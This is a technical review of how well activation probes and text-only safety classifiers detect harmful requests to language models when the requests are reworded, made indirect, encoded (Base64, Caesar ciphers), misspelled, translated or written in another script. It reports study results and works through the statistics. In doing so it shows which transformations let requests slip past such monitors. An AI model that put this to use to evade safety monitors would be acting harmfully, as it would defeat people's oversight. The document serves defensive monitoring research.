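The text classifiers used the same training prompts as the probes. One was a TF-IDF classifier on words and word pairs. Two others used sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a much smaller neural network trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. The researchers also tested Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and Latent Guard, a detector proposed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Latent Guard measures how much closer a prompt's activations are to the average for harmful prompts than to the average for harmless ones, and averages the result over layers.

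On ordinary held-out prompts every method looked excellent. The activation-based ones had an AUROC of at least 0.998, and TF-IDF had 0.96 to 0.98. On the reworded set, the medians over the 15 models were:

| Method (2,000 training prompts per class, except Llama Guard 3) | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Small neural-network probe | 0.809 | 36.0% |
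| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| TF-IDF | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence embeddings, logistic regression | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Sentence embeddings, small neural network | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 39.5% |

The cut-off in the last column flags as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, a median of 4.5%. The models themselves refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts.

The activation methods in the table read the last token of the request. The linear probe held up better than word counts, with a small advantage of 0.06 that was clearly above zero in 14 of the 15 models. It only tied with sentence embeddings, the strongest text baseline, so the activations of models with up to 32 billion parameters contained little useful information beyond what a small sentence encoder provides. The probe may still be doing more than counting words, because embeddings also represent meaning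 to some extent. With 500 training prompts per class instead of 2,000, the best activation method did slightly worse than the embeddings, at 0.77 against 0.80.

The one clear exception was harmful requests with persuasion framing, where the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of the logistic regression on embeddings, and the probe did better in all 15 models. Latent Guard's AUROC was 0.10 to 0.37 lower on these prompts than on their plain versions, even with more training data, while the linear probe's did not drop once it had 2,000 examples per class.

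Slang, dialect, misspelling and other surface rewordings mattered much less. They lowered Latent Guard's AUROC by 0.02 with 2,000 training examples per class and by 0.08 with 100. Small edits to wording therefore don't seem to break activation-based detectors trained on varied enough examples.

The pooled AUROC of 0.809 reflects the combined effect of rewording and hard negatives, not just transfer. The researchers applied only the jailbreak-style wrapping to both classes. They made the other harmful prompts sound milder and the other harmless ones more alarming. One language model wrote the alarming prompts, which then passed a check by another. The researchers read ten pairs themselves and considered about two of them weak.

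Latent Guard caught 43.9% of the harmful prompts when it read the activations later, at the last formatting token before the reply. But the researchers showed that its score at that position follows each model's decision to refuse, by comparing pairs of models on prompts that one refused and the other answered. A score based only on the prompt would rank those prompts the same way for both models, whereas the late scores tended to match the decisions of the model they came from. The extra detections are therefore a poor guide to whether the model recognises a reworded request as harmful.

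### Asking the model to classify the prompt

If models can recognise harm when asked, asking them before reading their activations may help probes detect it. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe read the activations at the last token of that instruction, so the model never had to write the reply. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B on attack collections that were not in the probe's training data.

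To find out which part of the instruction mattered, they also tried a suffix with meaningless classes called A and B, one that only told the model to read carefully, and one that stated an unrelated fact. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in hundredths, compared with no suffix:

| Suffix | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
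| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Asking a model to classify seems to matter more than giving it meaningful labels. On Llama and Gemma, meaningless labels did as well as real ones, within the two-point margin the researchers had set for equivalence. The gains were largest on datasets where the probe had been weak, such as HarmBench, where Llama's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

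Gemma's activations suggest why the suffix helped. Without it, the harmful–harmless directions computed from different attack collections were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.18. With a classification suffix, the average cosine was 0.90, so a direction learned from one kind of attack also worked on others. Llama's and Qwen's directions were already well aligned without a suffix, which helps explain why Qwen gained little but not why Llama gained more.

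At a cut-off that flags 1% of harmless prompts, naming the real classes raised Llama's detection rate by 19.6 percentage points, while the A/B suffix lowered it by 8.4. A monitor that must avoid false alarms would probably need the real labels.

David and Fomin present the A/B result as a partial answer to Wang, Wei and colleagues. They argue that the improvement cannot come from a trigger-word shortcut because the A/B suffix contains no attack vocabulary. This rules out trigger words in the suffix, but the probe could still depend on trigger words in the user's message. David and Fomin don't claim to have answered the point about instructional patterns, because the suffix is itself such a pattern, and they say that a more transferable score doesn't prove that the probe detects harm.

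Their experiment has other substantial limits. On Qwen, the suffix beat the "read carefully" one on only four of nine collections, so they don't claim an effect specific to classification for that model. The models were read at different layers and Qwen ran in its reasoning mode, so differences between models are hard to interpret. All the benchmarks are chat-style. The suffix improves ranking but doesn't fix the cut-off. The experiment moves between collections instead of rewording the same requests, so it is only indirect evidence about paraphrase.

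### The same request, stated less plainly

There appears to be no controlled test of activation probes on euphemism alone. Such a test would replace explicit terms with coded ones, keep the intent fixed, and compare a frozen probe with a word-based classifier. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) is the nearest substitute. It varies how plainly a request states its aim.

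Karne took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. One version was the original, and a language model wrote the other two. Two other models checked that a full answer to each rewritten version would satisfy the original request and vice versa. Human annotators confirmed the results on a sample, though they found it harder to tell the direct versions from the blunt ones.

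The probes read activations from Gemma-4-31B and were trained on 3,000 other prompts. The text guards, which include Llama Guard 3, read only the prompt's text. Each monitor used one fixed cut-off, which flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat messages.

| Monitor | AUROC: indirect | AUROC: direct | AUROC: blunt | Flagged: indirect | Flagged: direct | Flagged: blunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 43% | 79% | 94% |
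| Attention probe (weights all tokens) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 45% | 94% | 99% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 44% | 72% | 87% |
| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard (text) | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (text) | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 59% | 74% | 76% |

The linear probe's AUROC falls by only 0.07 between the direct and indirect versions, but its detection rate almost halves. The lower AUROC roughly accounts for this drop. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves with equal spread, AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.91 correspond to catching about 72% and 33% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate. A new cut-off could therefore recover only part of the lost detection rate.

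The activation probes had no consistent advantage over the text-only guards. WildGuard beat both probes on the indirect requests, and Llama Guard 3 did far worse. None of these monitors classifies by word counts, so the results don't show how much of the probes' remaining ability came from vocabulary that survived the rewriting. The harmless comparison messages were also easy to tell apart from the harmful requests, so the probes might do less well at ranking indirect harmful requests above harmless ones that are also phrased indirectly.

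In eight attempts at each request, Gemma answered only 12 of the blunt requests at least once, but 340 of the indirect ones. The linear probe caught 67% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused but only 21% of those it answered, for which a monitor would be most useful.

Whether this counts as surface dependence depends on when two requests count as the same. By Karne's test, they are the same if one answer serves both. Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one, and two automated graders judged at least one of its answers harmful for 297 of them, which supports treating the two forms as the same request. The text of an indirect request is still weaker evidence about the person asking, because more people with innocent purposes would write it. A lower score is therefore reasonable for a detector that estimates intent from the text, but a failure for one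 that estimates how dangerous an answer would be.

An intervention on Qwen3Guard suggests that bluntness itself affects whether the model flags a request. Karne calculated the average change in the model's activations from indirect to blunt versions of requests, then added that change while it processed other indirect requests, leaving their text the same. The share it flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A direction calculated only from harmless messages, rewritten in the same three ways, raised the share to 96%, and a random direction of the same length had no effect. Karne tried the intervention on only one text guard and not on a probe.

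Further training reduced the problem in the same guard. When Karne trained it on harmful requests at all three levels, it caught nearly all the indirect ones but began to flag 16% of indirectly phrased harmless messages. Adding harmless messages at all three levels cut that to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the held-out indirect requests that Gemma answers. A classifier can use a style of wording as a clue to the label if that style appears under only one label in training. The same should apply to probes, though Karne retrained only text guards.

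### Why a euphemism needs context and knowledge

Readers can usually work out an indirectly phrased request from its ordinary words, but they may not be able to if it uses a coded word, such as "snow" for cocaine. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (2021), a study of slang such as names for drugs, notes that a single sentence often isn't enough to tell what such a word stands for.

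Context changes the odds. Suppose people use a term in its coded sense 5% of the time, and a particular cue, such as a price per gram, is 40 times as common around the coded uses. The odds that a use with the cue is coded are

(0.05 / 0.95) × 40 ≈ 2.1

or a probability of about 68%. Without the cue it stays near 5%. A probe can benefit from the cue only if it is in the prompt, and only if the model has learned what the term can mean. Slang coined after the model's training data was collected would normally keep its literal meaning in the activations unless the prompt explains it.

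Models know some codes better than others. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, studied dogwhistles, expressions that have an innocent meaning for most people and a second, often hateful one for a small group. How well GPT-3 identified them varied widely with the type of expression and the group it targeted, and hateful text that used them escaped toxicity detection. In *Keyword-Oriented Multimodal Modeling for Euphemism Identification* (2025), the model Qwen-VL wrongly took "7", a code word in a collection of drug slang, to mean morphine.

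Hate speech research offers the closest evidence on whether a classifier can learn to detect harm without explicit vocabulary. *HatePrototypes* (Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin, 2025) cites earlier work from 2021 in which functional tests, which check one ability at a time with short, purpose-written examples, exposed errors on euphemisms. For *ImpScore* (2024), researchers sorted hateful sentences by how implicit they were and asked GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B whether each was problematic. The accuracy of both models and of OpenAI's moderation tool fell as the sentences became more implicit. Each level contained different sentences, so other differences between them may have contributed.

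Proskurina and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each class and gave a new sentence the label of the closer average. They used BERT-base and OPT-125M, both tiny by current standards, after additional training on hate speech. When that training used mostly explicit hate and the averages came from 500 labelled implicit examples per class, accuracy on implicit hate was 64% for BERT and 69% for OPT. About 35% of the implicit hate collection is hateful, so labelling everything harmless would be right roughly 65% of the time. The activations carried some signal, since the average F1 over the two classes was 61 for BERT and 67 for OPT, out of 100, compared with about 39 for labelling everything harmless. Models trained on implicit hate reached 75% and 78% accuracy. The models did worst on incitement, which often takes the form of a neutral or even positive appeal to a group.

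Linear probes can do better when they are trained on implicit hate. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025), a linear probe on NV-Embed embeddings came within about two points of a fully fine-tuned version of the same model on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated implicit hate. On two other collections, the probe did worse than a different, fine-tuned model. Like probes trained and tested in the same language, these probes were trained on the kind of text they were tested on, so the results don't show that a probe trained on explicit requests would find the same information.

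Material for a controlled test exists. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) used language models to separate coded from ordinary uses of the same terms, and collected 16,550 coded examples from formal and informal writing. Pairing these with ordinary uses would put the same coded word in both classes, so a classifier that counted only that word would score 0.5. The texts are political speech and social media posts, so a test on harmful requests would still need new prompts, with enough context for a person who knows the slang to tell which sense is meant.

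## Base64, ciphers, altered spelling and changed script

Encoding a request changes its surface text more than almost any rewording could, but anyone who knows the rule can recover every letter of the original. A euphemism, by contrast, leaves the reader to guess what the writer meant.

### What happens to the tokens

The harmless word "garden" shows how much the surface changes:

| Change | Result | Can a program restore the original? |
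|---|---|---|
| Each letter moved one place along the alphabet (a Caesar cipher) | hbsefo | Yes, exactly |
| Each letter replaced by its decimal character code | 103 97 114 100 101 110 | Yes, exactly |
| Base64 | Z2FyZGVu | Yes, exactly |
| Digits in place of some letters | g4rd3n | Usually |
| Typing error | gadren | Usually |
| The Hindi word for garden, बगीचा, in Latin letters | bagicha | Not always, because people spell it in several ways |

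"Garden" is normally a single token, whose vector the model has learned from many sentences about gardens. The tokenizer will typically break its Base64 form, "Z2FyZGVu", into short pieces common in web addresses and program files, and the vectors for those pieces have nothing to do with gardens. The activations can resemble those for "garden" only if the model's layers combine the pieces and decode the word.

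A probe trained on English therefore depends on the model decoding the text before it writes anything, without a partial answer to build on. The main exception is a cue that survives without decoding, such as length. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so a long prompt is still long after encoding.

An encoded prompt contains almost no words that a frozen English word-based classifier was trained on, so the classifier scores about 0.5. How well a retrained classifier does depends on the encoding, even among encodings that are equally easy to reverse. Shifting every letter one place in the alphabet always turns a given word into the same string, so retraining restores the English scores, as with the invented words discussed earlier. Base64 also encodes the spaces, and it works on three characters at a time, so a word's encoding depends on where the word starts. For example,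 "garden" is Z2FyZGVu on its own, but "a garden" is YSBnYXJkZW4=. A whole prompt becomes one long string that probably occurs nowhere else, so a retrained word-based classifier has no repeated words to learn from. A classifier that uses character sequences might still learn something.

### A preliminary result from Anthropic

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported an early test of encoded prompts in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024). They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to separate harmful questions about biological weapons from harmless ones. One kind of classifier read the raw activations from a model's middle layer, and the other read the features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from those activations.

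One test set was a copy of another, translated or encoded into forms that included Korean, Hebrew and Base64. The AUROC on it was 0.90 for raw activations and 0.96 for features, a wider gap than on the original set. Both scores are far higher than a classifier relying on English vocabulary could reach on that mixture.

The pooled AUROCs are also hard to break down, because each combines all the languages and encodings. A classifier could rank Korean prompts almost perfectly, do little better than guess on Base64, and still reach 0.90 overall. Pooling also lowers the AUROC when scores shift between forms. If all scores are lower in Base64 than in Korean, a harmless Korean prompt can outrank a harmful Base64 one, even when the ranking within each form is perfect. Features might do better partly because their scores move less from one form to another.

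Some of the transfer may also have had little to do with harm. One feature that counted towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit, which can survive translation. It was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic sets, including the translated one, and mostly in harmless prompts. When Bricken and colleagues removed the feature and retrained, performance fell on those sets but stayed about the same on prompts written by people.

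Altered spelling appears in one example, a biology student's question about long-term complications of pneumonia. Both classifiers labelled the question harmless in standard spelling. When it was rewritten in shorthand, with spellings such as "neumonia" and "bioligy", the raw-activation classifier changed its label and the feature classifier did not. The misspellings would also have caused errors in a classifier that counts words, but probably not in one that counts character sequences, since "neumonia" keeps six of the seven three-letter sequences in "pneumonia". The study mentions word counting as an older technique but doesn't test it.

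Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. They also consider raw activations a strong baseline, and perhaps the better choice when only performance matters.

### How OMNIGuard chooses a layer

A year later, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, tested 20 encodings alongside 53 natural languages. They used Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than most of those in the translation studies, and began by looking for a layer where a sentence has similar activations whatever language it is in. They averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens and calculated, for every layer,

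U-Score = average of cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − average of cos(eᵢ, lⱼ) over all i ≠ j

Here eᵢ is the vector for English sentence i, and lᵢ is the vector for the same sentence in another language or cipher. The first average compares each sentence with its own translation, and the second compares it with translations of other sentences. Without the subtraction, a layer that gave every sentence a similar vector would score high. If the average cosine were 0.90 for translations and 0.88 for unrelated sentences, the layer would score only 0.02.

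For natural languages, the score peaked at layer 57 of 81. For ciphers it was much lower, so even a 70-billion-parameter model places an encoded sentence only loosely near its original. On four collections that contain both toxic and non-toxic text, classifiers built on layer 57 averaged 73.4% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for layer 10, 68.3% for layer 75 and 59.1% for the last layer.

Verma and colleagues took 2,800 English prompts, half of them harmful, and rendered them in each of 73 languages and ciphers. They trained their classifier, a small neural network with two hidden layers, on 37 of these, including eight ciphers (six Caesar shifts, decimal character codes and hexadecimal). The 12 held-out ciphers included eight other Caesar shifts and Base64. Because the classifier isn't linear, its success doesn't show that a linear probe would work as well.

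This design therefore tests something easier than transfer from plain English. The classifier's training data included encoded text with both labels and close relatives of most of the test ciphers. Some test languages also had close relatives in the training set, with Bosnian in training and Croatian in the test, Swedish in training and Norwegian in the test, and Indonesian in training and Malay in the test. A word-based classifier trained on the same 37 forms could have worked on some of the held-out languages through shared vocabulary, but the study doesn't include one. The study also used sentences from all 73 forms to choose the layer, so the held-out languages and ciphers were not entirely new.

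### What the accuracy figures measure

Average accuracy was 86.22% on the natural languages and 73.06% on the ciphers. The appendix divides the natural languages further and gives corresponding figures for several text-only guard models, including PolyGuard, which was trained on 17 languages, and a "defensive" version of AegisGuard that flags more readily.

| Classifier | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Ciphers |
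|---|---|---|---|
| OMNIGuard | 88.25% | 85.56% | 73.06% |
| PolyGuard | 94.47% | 79.22% | 21.28% |
| AegisGuard, defensive | 88.14% | 76.26% | 83.21% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.23% | 75.84% | 24.74% |
| Flagging every prompt (calculated) | about 86% | about 86% | about 86% |

The last row is calculated from the make-up of the seven translated benchmarks. Five contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier can't lose points for false alarms on them. The other two are split about evenly between toxic and non-toxic text. A classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on the five and about 50% on the two, or roughly 86% on average. OMNIGuard's figure for natural languages is almost the same, and its figure for ciphers is lower.

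AegisGuard's lead on ciphers suggests the same problem. It has seven billion parameters and reads only the text, so it probably can't decode most of these ciphers and may be flagging whatever it can't decode. A classifier that flagged a random 82% of encoded prompts, harmful and harmless alike, would match OMNIGuard's score of about 73%.

The two mixed collections are more informative. OMNIGuard's accuracy on them, averaged over all 73 languages and ciphers, was 76.7% and 75.1%, well above 50%, so it can tell toxic text from harmless text in at least some of the languages or ciphers. The averages don't show whether it can do so in ciphers. Random guessing on all 20 ciphers and about 87% accuracy on the natural languages would also average 76.7%. That is quite possible, since OMNIGuard reached 93.2% on that collection in English. Detecting toxic comments is also a different task from detecting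 requests for dangerous help.

OMNIGuard scored 93.6% to 94.6% on four multilingual benchmarks, including MultiJail, but these also contain only harmful prompts. On a mix of toxic and ordinary text, its accuracy was 68.7% in Thai and 73.1% in Ukrainian, compared with about 61% and 50% for flagging everything. So there is some evidence that it recognises harm in natural languages, but it is weaker than the headline figure suggests. For ciphers, the published numbers don't show that the classifier recognises harm at all.

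Verma and colleagues checked whether the model could understand each form by asking it to judge the sentiment of film-review sentences in the same languages and ciphers. Sentiment accuracy and harm-detection accuracy generally rose together, but in some forms harm detection was fairly accurate while sentiment accuracy was near chance. The activations may contain information that the model doesn't use in its answers, though a classifier that flags unreadable text would produce the same pattern.

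A final experiment tested a classifier trained only on English on prompts presented as program code, half of them harmful. Accuracy was close to 50%, then rose to nearly 100% with fewer than five examples. The examples may only have moved a misplaced cut-off, as a few labelled prompts did in the translation tests. They could also have taught the classifier to tell two sources apart, because the harmful prompts were AdvBench instructions and the harmless ones came from a collection of comments. The classifier's AUROC before it was given any examples would have shown which explanation was more likely.

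### The same probe before and after the model learns a cipher

A cleaner experiment changes the model's ability to read encoded text and keeps the probe the same. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* trained four kinds of probe in Llama-3.1-8B on plain-text conversations to detect attempts to get help with biological weapons, then tested the probes on conversations in five ciphers. The ciphers, which include decimal character codes and a scrambled alphabet, are all uncommon in ordinary training text.

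Across the ciphers and probes, AUROC initially ranged from 0.57 to 0.67. After additional training taught the model to read a cipher, the same probes scored between 0.96 and 0.99 on it without retraining, compared with a best plain-text score of 0.999. The probes therefore failed at first because the model's activations lacked the signal they detect, not because of a flaw in the probes such as a direction that only works for English words.

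Changing the language barely affected the same kinds of probe, because the model could already read the text. Two of them, trained only on English conversations, had an AUROC above 0.996 on conversations in other languages. These conversations were not translations of the English ones, so the comparison is loose, but the scores are far above the 0.6 on ciphers the model had not learned.

The early scores were a little above 0.5, perhaps because some harmful conversations differ from harmless ones in length. The plain-text score of 0.999 suggests that the harmless conversations were easy to tell from the harmful ones, so the model may have needed to decode only enough to identify the subject. Testing the probe on hard negatives in the same ciphers would show whether it still distinguishes a question about vaccine research from a request for a weapon.

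*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A probe trained only on plain text detected harm poorly in unfamiliar ciphers, but did much better once its training included one family of ciphers. However, the encoded test sets contained only harmful prompts, so a probe that flagged every encoded prompt would also have scored well.

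### Ordinary typing errors

Typing errors change far less of a prompt than a cipher does, and usually leave it readable to the model. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested a linear probe on the kinds of errors a hurried user makes. They trained the probe on Llama-3.1-8B with 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets, then added errors to the test prompts, such as letters from neighbouring keys, stray capitals and full stops in place of question marks. The prompts had 3.3 altered characters on average, mostly near the end.

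The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so reporting the AUROC alone would have missed the damage. A new cut-off couldn't restore the detection rate because the harmful prompts' scores had dropped more than the harmless prompts' scores had risen. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detection rate fell by only 2.8 percentage points.

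The loss depended mainly on which tokens the probe read. The table gives the change in detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, in percentage points:

| What the probe reads | A few errors, mostly near the end | An error in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| The last token of the message | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| The average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| All tokens, averaged after a small neural network | −0.3 | −16.8 |
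| All tokens, weighted by attention | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| All tokens, keeping only the strongest signals | −0.5 | −3.9 |

For the last-token probe, a few errors near the end did more harm than errors throughout the message, because each error mainly affected the activations close to it. In all three models tested, a typing error rotated the activation vector at that token by 43° to 56° on average, but less than 15% of the effect remained about ten tokens later. A probe that reads one token is therefore vulnerable to errors near that token, while one that takes a plain average over all tokens is vulnerable to errors spread throughout the message.

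Training the probe on prompts with typing errors raised its detection rate on the altered set to 93.8%. The researchers got better results by adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and retraining the probe to read the end of that text. The detection rate then reached 98.7% with errors and 99.3% without. David and Fomin had used a similar suffix to ask the model for a classification, but here its main purpose is to put distance between the errors and the tokens the probe reads.

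These errors hardly changed what the prompts meant. A language model compared three models' replies to clean and altered versions of 100 prompts and judged that the models had understood the same request in 94.6% of cases. The replies were equivalent in only 76.6% of cases, and the difference was greater when every second word had an error.

David and colleagues did not run a word-based classifier, which might well have beaten the last-token probe here. Three altered characters spoil at most three words and leave the rest of a long prompt unchanged, so typing errors are a poor test of whether a probe depends on vocabulary. They do show that the score also depends on surface features such as the position of a mistake, which has nothing to do with harm. This effect is much smaller than that of unfamiliar data. On datasets left out of training, the AUROC was already between 0.81 and 0.92 before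 any errors were added.

Activations also encode whether a text is misspelled. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) studied errors in jamo, the letters that Korean writing combines into syllable blocks. A linear probe trained on three types of error distinguished misspelled questions from clean ones when the errors were of a fourth type, with a mean AUROC between 0.905 and 0.943 depending on the model. If a harm probe's harmful examples came from hasty forum posts and its harmless ones from edited text, the probe could treat careless spelling as evidence of harm and flag a clumsy but innocent question like the one about pneumonia.

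### The same language in another script

Many people write Hindi, Arabic or Greek in Latin letters when they type on a phone. This changes every character and every token, but the language and the meaning stay the same. No published study seems to have tested a harm probe on requests rewritten this way, although such text must be common in real chat traffic.

Balani and Panda could not separate the effect of scarce training data from that of a tokenizer that breaks words into many pieces. Testing the same sentences in two scripts would help, because it changes the tokens without changing the language or requiring a translator. If a probe trained on English did much better on one script than on the other, translation errors could not explain the difference, since both versions would contain the same errors.

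The result would still need careful interpretation, because a model may have seen far more text in one script than in the other. A program that converts Hindi to Latin letters will also produce more regular spelling than people do. Serbian would be a convenient place to start, because its speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters and a program can convert Cyrillic text to Latin by a fixed rule, without guessing at anyone's spelling. A word-based classifier trained on Serbian in one script would fail on the other. Testing a probe in the same way could show whether it responds to the language or the letters.

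## Finding out why a probe failed to transfer

A probe that catches 84% of harmful requests in English might catch only 31% of them after translation. Surface dependence would explain the drop, but it is one of five common causes:

- The probe relied on a surface feature of the English prompts, such as vocabulary, phrasing or punctuation, and the alteration removed that feature.
- The model doesn't understand the altered text, so its activations don't represent what the prompt asks for.
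- The alteration changed what the prompt asks for, so the harmful or harmless label is wrong.
- All the scores moved, and the old cut-off no longer separates the two classes.
- The activations carry the signal, but at a different token or layer from the one the probe reads.

Several of these can happen at once, and a low detection rate is compatible with any of them.

### Two failures with the same detection rate

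Suppose a probe's scores on English prompts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 2 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. If the probe flags every prompt that scores above 1, it catches Φ(2 − 1) = Φ(1), or 84%, of the harmful prompts and flags Φ(0 − 1) = Φ(−1), or 16%, of the harmless ones, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

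An alteration can move these curves in different ways while the cut-off stays at 1:

| | Harmful mean | Harmless mean | Detection rate | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 0.92 |
| Both means 1.5 lower | 0.5 | −1.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 0.92 |
| Only the harmful mean 1.5 lower | 0.5 | 0 | 31% | 16% | 0.64 |
| Both means 1.5 higher | 3.5 | 1.5 | 99% | 69% | 0.92 |

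Two of these rows have a detection rate of 31%, but only one of the failures is easy to repair. If the harmful and harmless means both fell, moving the cut-off to −0.5 restores the English results exactly. If only the harmful mean fell, the same move restores detection to 84%, but the probe then flags 69% of harmless prompts.

The AUROC column comes from a short calculation. Draw one harmful prompt with score X₁ and one harmless prompt with score X₀. AUROC is the chance that the difference D = X₁ − X₀ is above zero. If the two curves have means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same standard deviation σ, then D also follows a bell curve. Its mean is μ₁ − μ₀. The variances add up to 2σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. Therefore

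AUROC = P(D > 0) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / (σ√2)) = Φ(d′/√2), where d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ

The quantity d′ is the distance between the two means divided by the spread of the scores. In English d′ is 2, so the AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92. When only the harmful mean falls, d′ is 0.5 and the AUROC is Φ(0.5/√2) = 0.64. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) uses this model to simulate biased medical data. It adds the same amount m to both means, so m cancels in the subtraction and the AUROC doesn't change.

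If the spreads differ, √(σ₁² + σ₀²) replaces σ√2, as in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025). The AUROC can then fall without any change in the means. For example, if translation doubled the spread of the harmful scores and changed nothing else, the AUROC would drop from 0.92 to Φ(2/√5), about 0.81.

Pooling languages, as in Anthropic's mixed test set of translations and encodings, also lowers the AUROC. If half the prompts are in English and half are in a language where both means are 1.5 lower, the AUROC is 0.92 within each language but only 0.87 overall. Researchers should therefore calculate the AUROC separately for each language or encoding.

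Scores can move up as well as down. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) tested a text-only guard model at one fixed threshold. The smaller version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts in English and a smaller share in every other language group, but it flagged many more harmless prompts in Indic and Southeast Asian languages. That resembles the last row of the table. Without AUROCs for those languages, it isn't clear how much a higher threshold would help.

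### Resetting the cut-off

If the AUROC is still high in the new language, a few labelled prompts in that language are enough to find a better cut-off. One simple method is to label k harmful and k harmless prompts and put the cut-off midway between their average scores. If the scores in each class have a standard deviation of 1, the midpoint has a standard error of 1/√(2k). This is 0.71 with one prompt per class and 0.27 with seven, which is small compared with a shift of 1.5 in the scores.

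Published results fit this arithmetic. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) applied an activation-based detector, calibrated on ordinary dialogue, to records of AI agents carrying out tasks. The original cut-off gave an F1 of 0.67, and resetting it with about 14 labelled examples brought the F1 close to the best any cut-off could achieve. Aziz and colleagues also repaired many cut-offs with one or two prompts per class. The cut-off can shift a long way. On datasets that Fomin had left out of training, the best cut-off for the classifier's output probability was 0.01, not the usual 0.5, and using it raised the F1 from 0.793 to 0.848. For a logistic regression, this moves the cut-off on the score from 0 to about −4.6.

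Setting a cut-off for a low false-positive rate takes far more data, although all of it can be harmless. On average, one harmless prompt in 100 scores above the correct 1% cut-off. A sample of 100 harmless prompts therefore has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no such prompt, in which case the researcher would set the cut-off too low. The sample also has to resemble what users send. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term *calibration transfer* for a threshold's ability to keep its false-positive rate on a different kind of harmless traffic, and warns that curated instructions can differ a lot from real conversations. A cut-off chosen on translated Alpaca prompts could still give a different false-positive rate on informal Swahili messages.

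### Whether the altered prompts kept their meaning

If the AUROC has fallen too, the labels are the next thing to check. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) translated factual questions from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Native speakers of Hindi, Bengali and Urdu and an intermediate speaker of German read 50 question–answer pairs for each language and type of question, 600 in total, and judged about 90% correct. Some of the translation systems the researchers tried turned the name of a company, Future Shop, into the Hindi for "shop of the future". The researchers chose the system that handled names best, and most of the remaining errors were in spelling.

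A sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate. If 45 of the 50 translations are correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), another study of detectors for false answers, translated its data into French, Bangla and Amharic, copied each label from the English original, and had people check the quality of the translations. For harmful requests, a fluent and mostly accurate translation can still have the wrong label, so reviewers should read the altered prompt without seeing the original and decide whether it asks for something harmful. The researchers can then remove every prompt whose label changed and recalculate the AUROC. If it returns to nearly the English level, the changed labels caused the drop.

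Back-translation is an easier check when no reader of the language is available. Balani and Panda compared the characters of the back-translated and original prompts, but running the frozen English probe on the back-translated prompts would also help, since they are in English and the language is no longer an obstacle. A poor score would mean that the requests lost something in one of the two translations. A good score is less conclusive, because translating back can restore an English double meaning that the foreign version had lost.

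### Whether the model understood them

The comprehension test should use the same language or encoding as the prompts and require about as much understanding as the probe's task. For example, the model could read an altered prompt and choose which of four English summaries fits it. At least one wrong summary should describe a different request on the same subject, because identifying the subject isn't enough to separate harmful prompts from hard negatives. Guessing would score 25%. Harmless prompts work best because a model might refuse to discuss a harmful one, and a refusal would look like a failure to understand.

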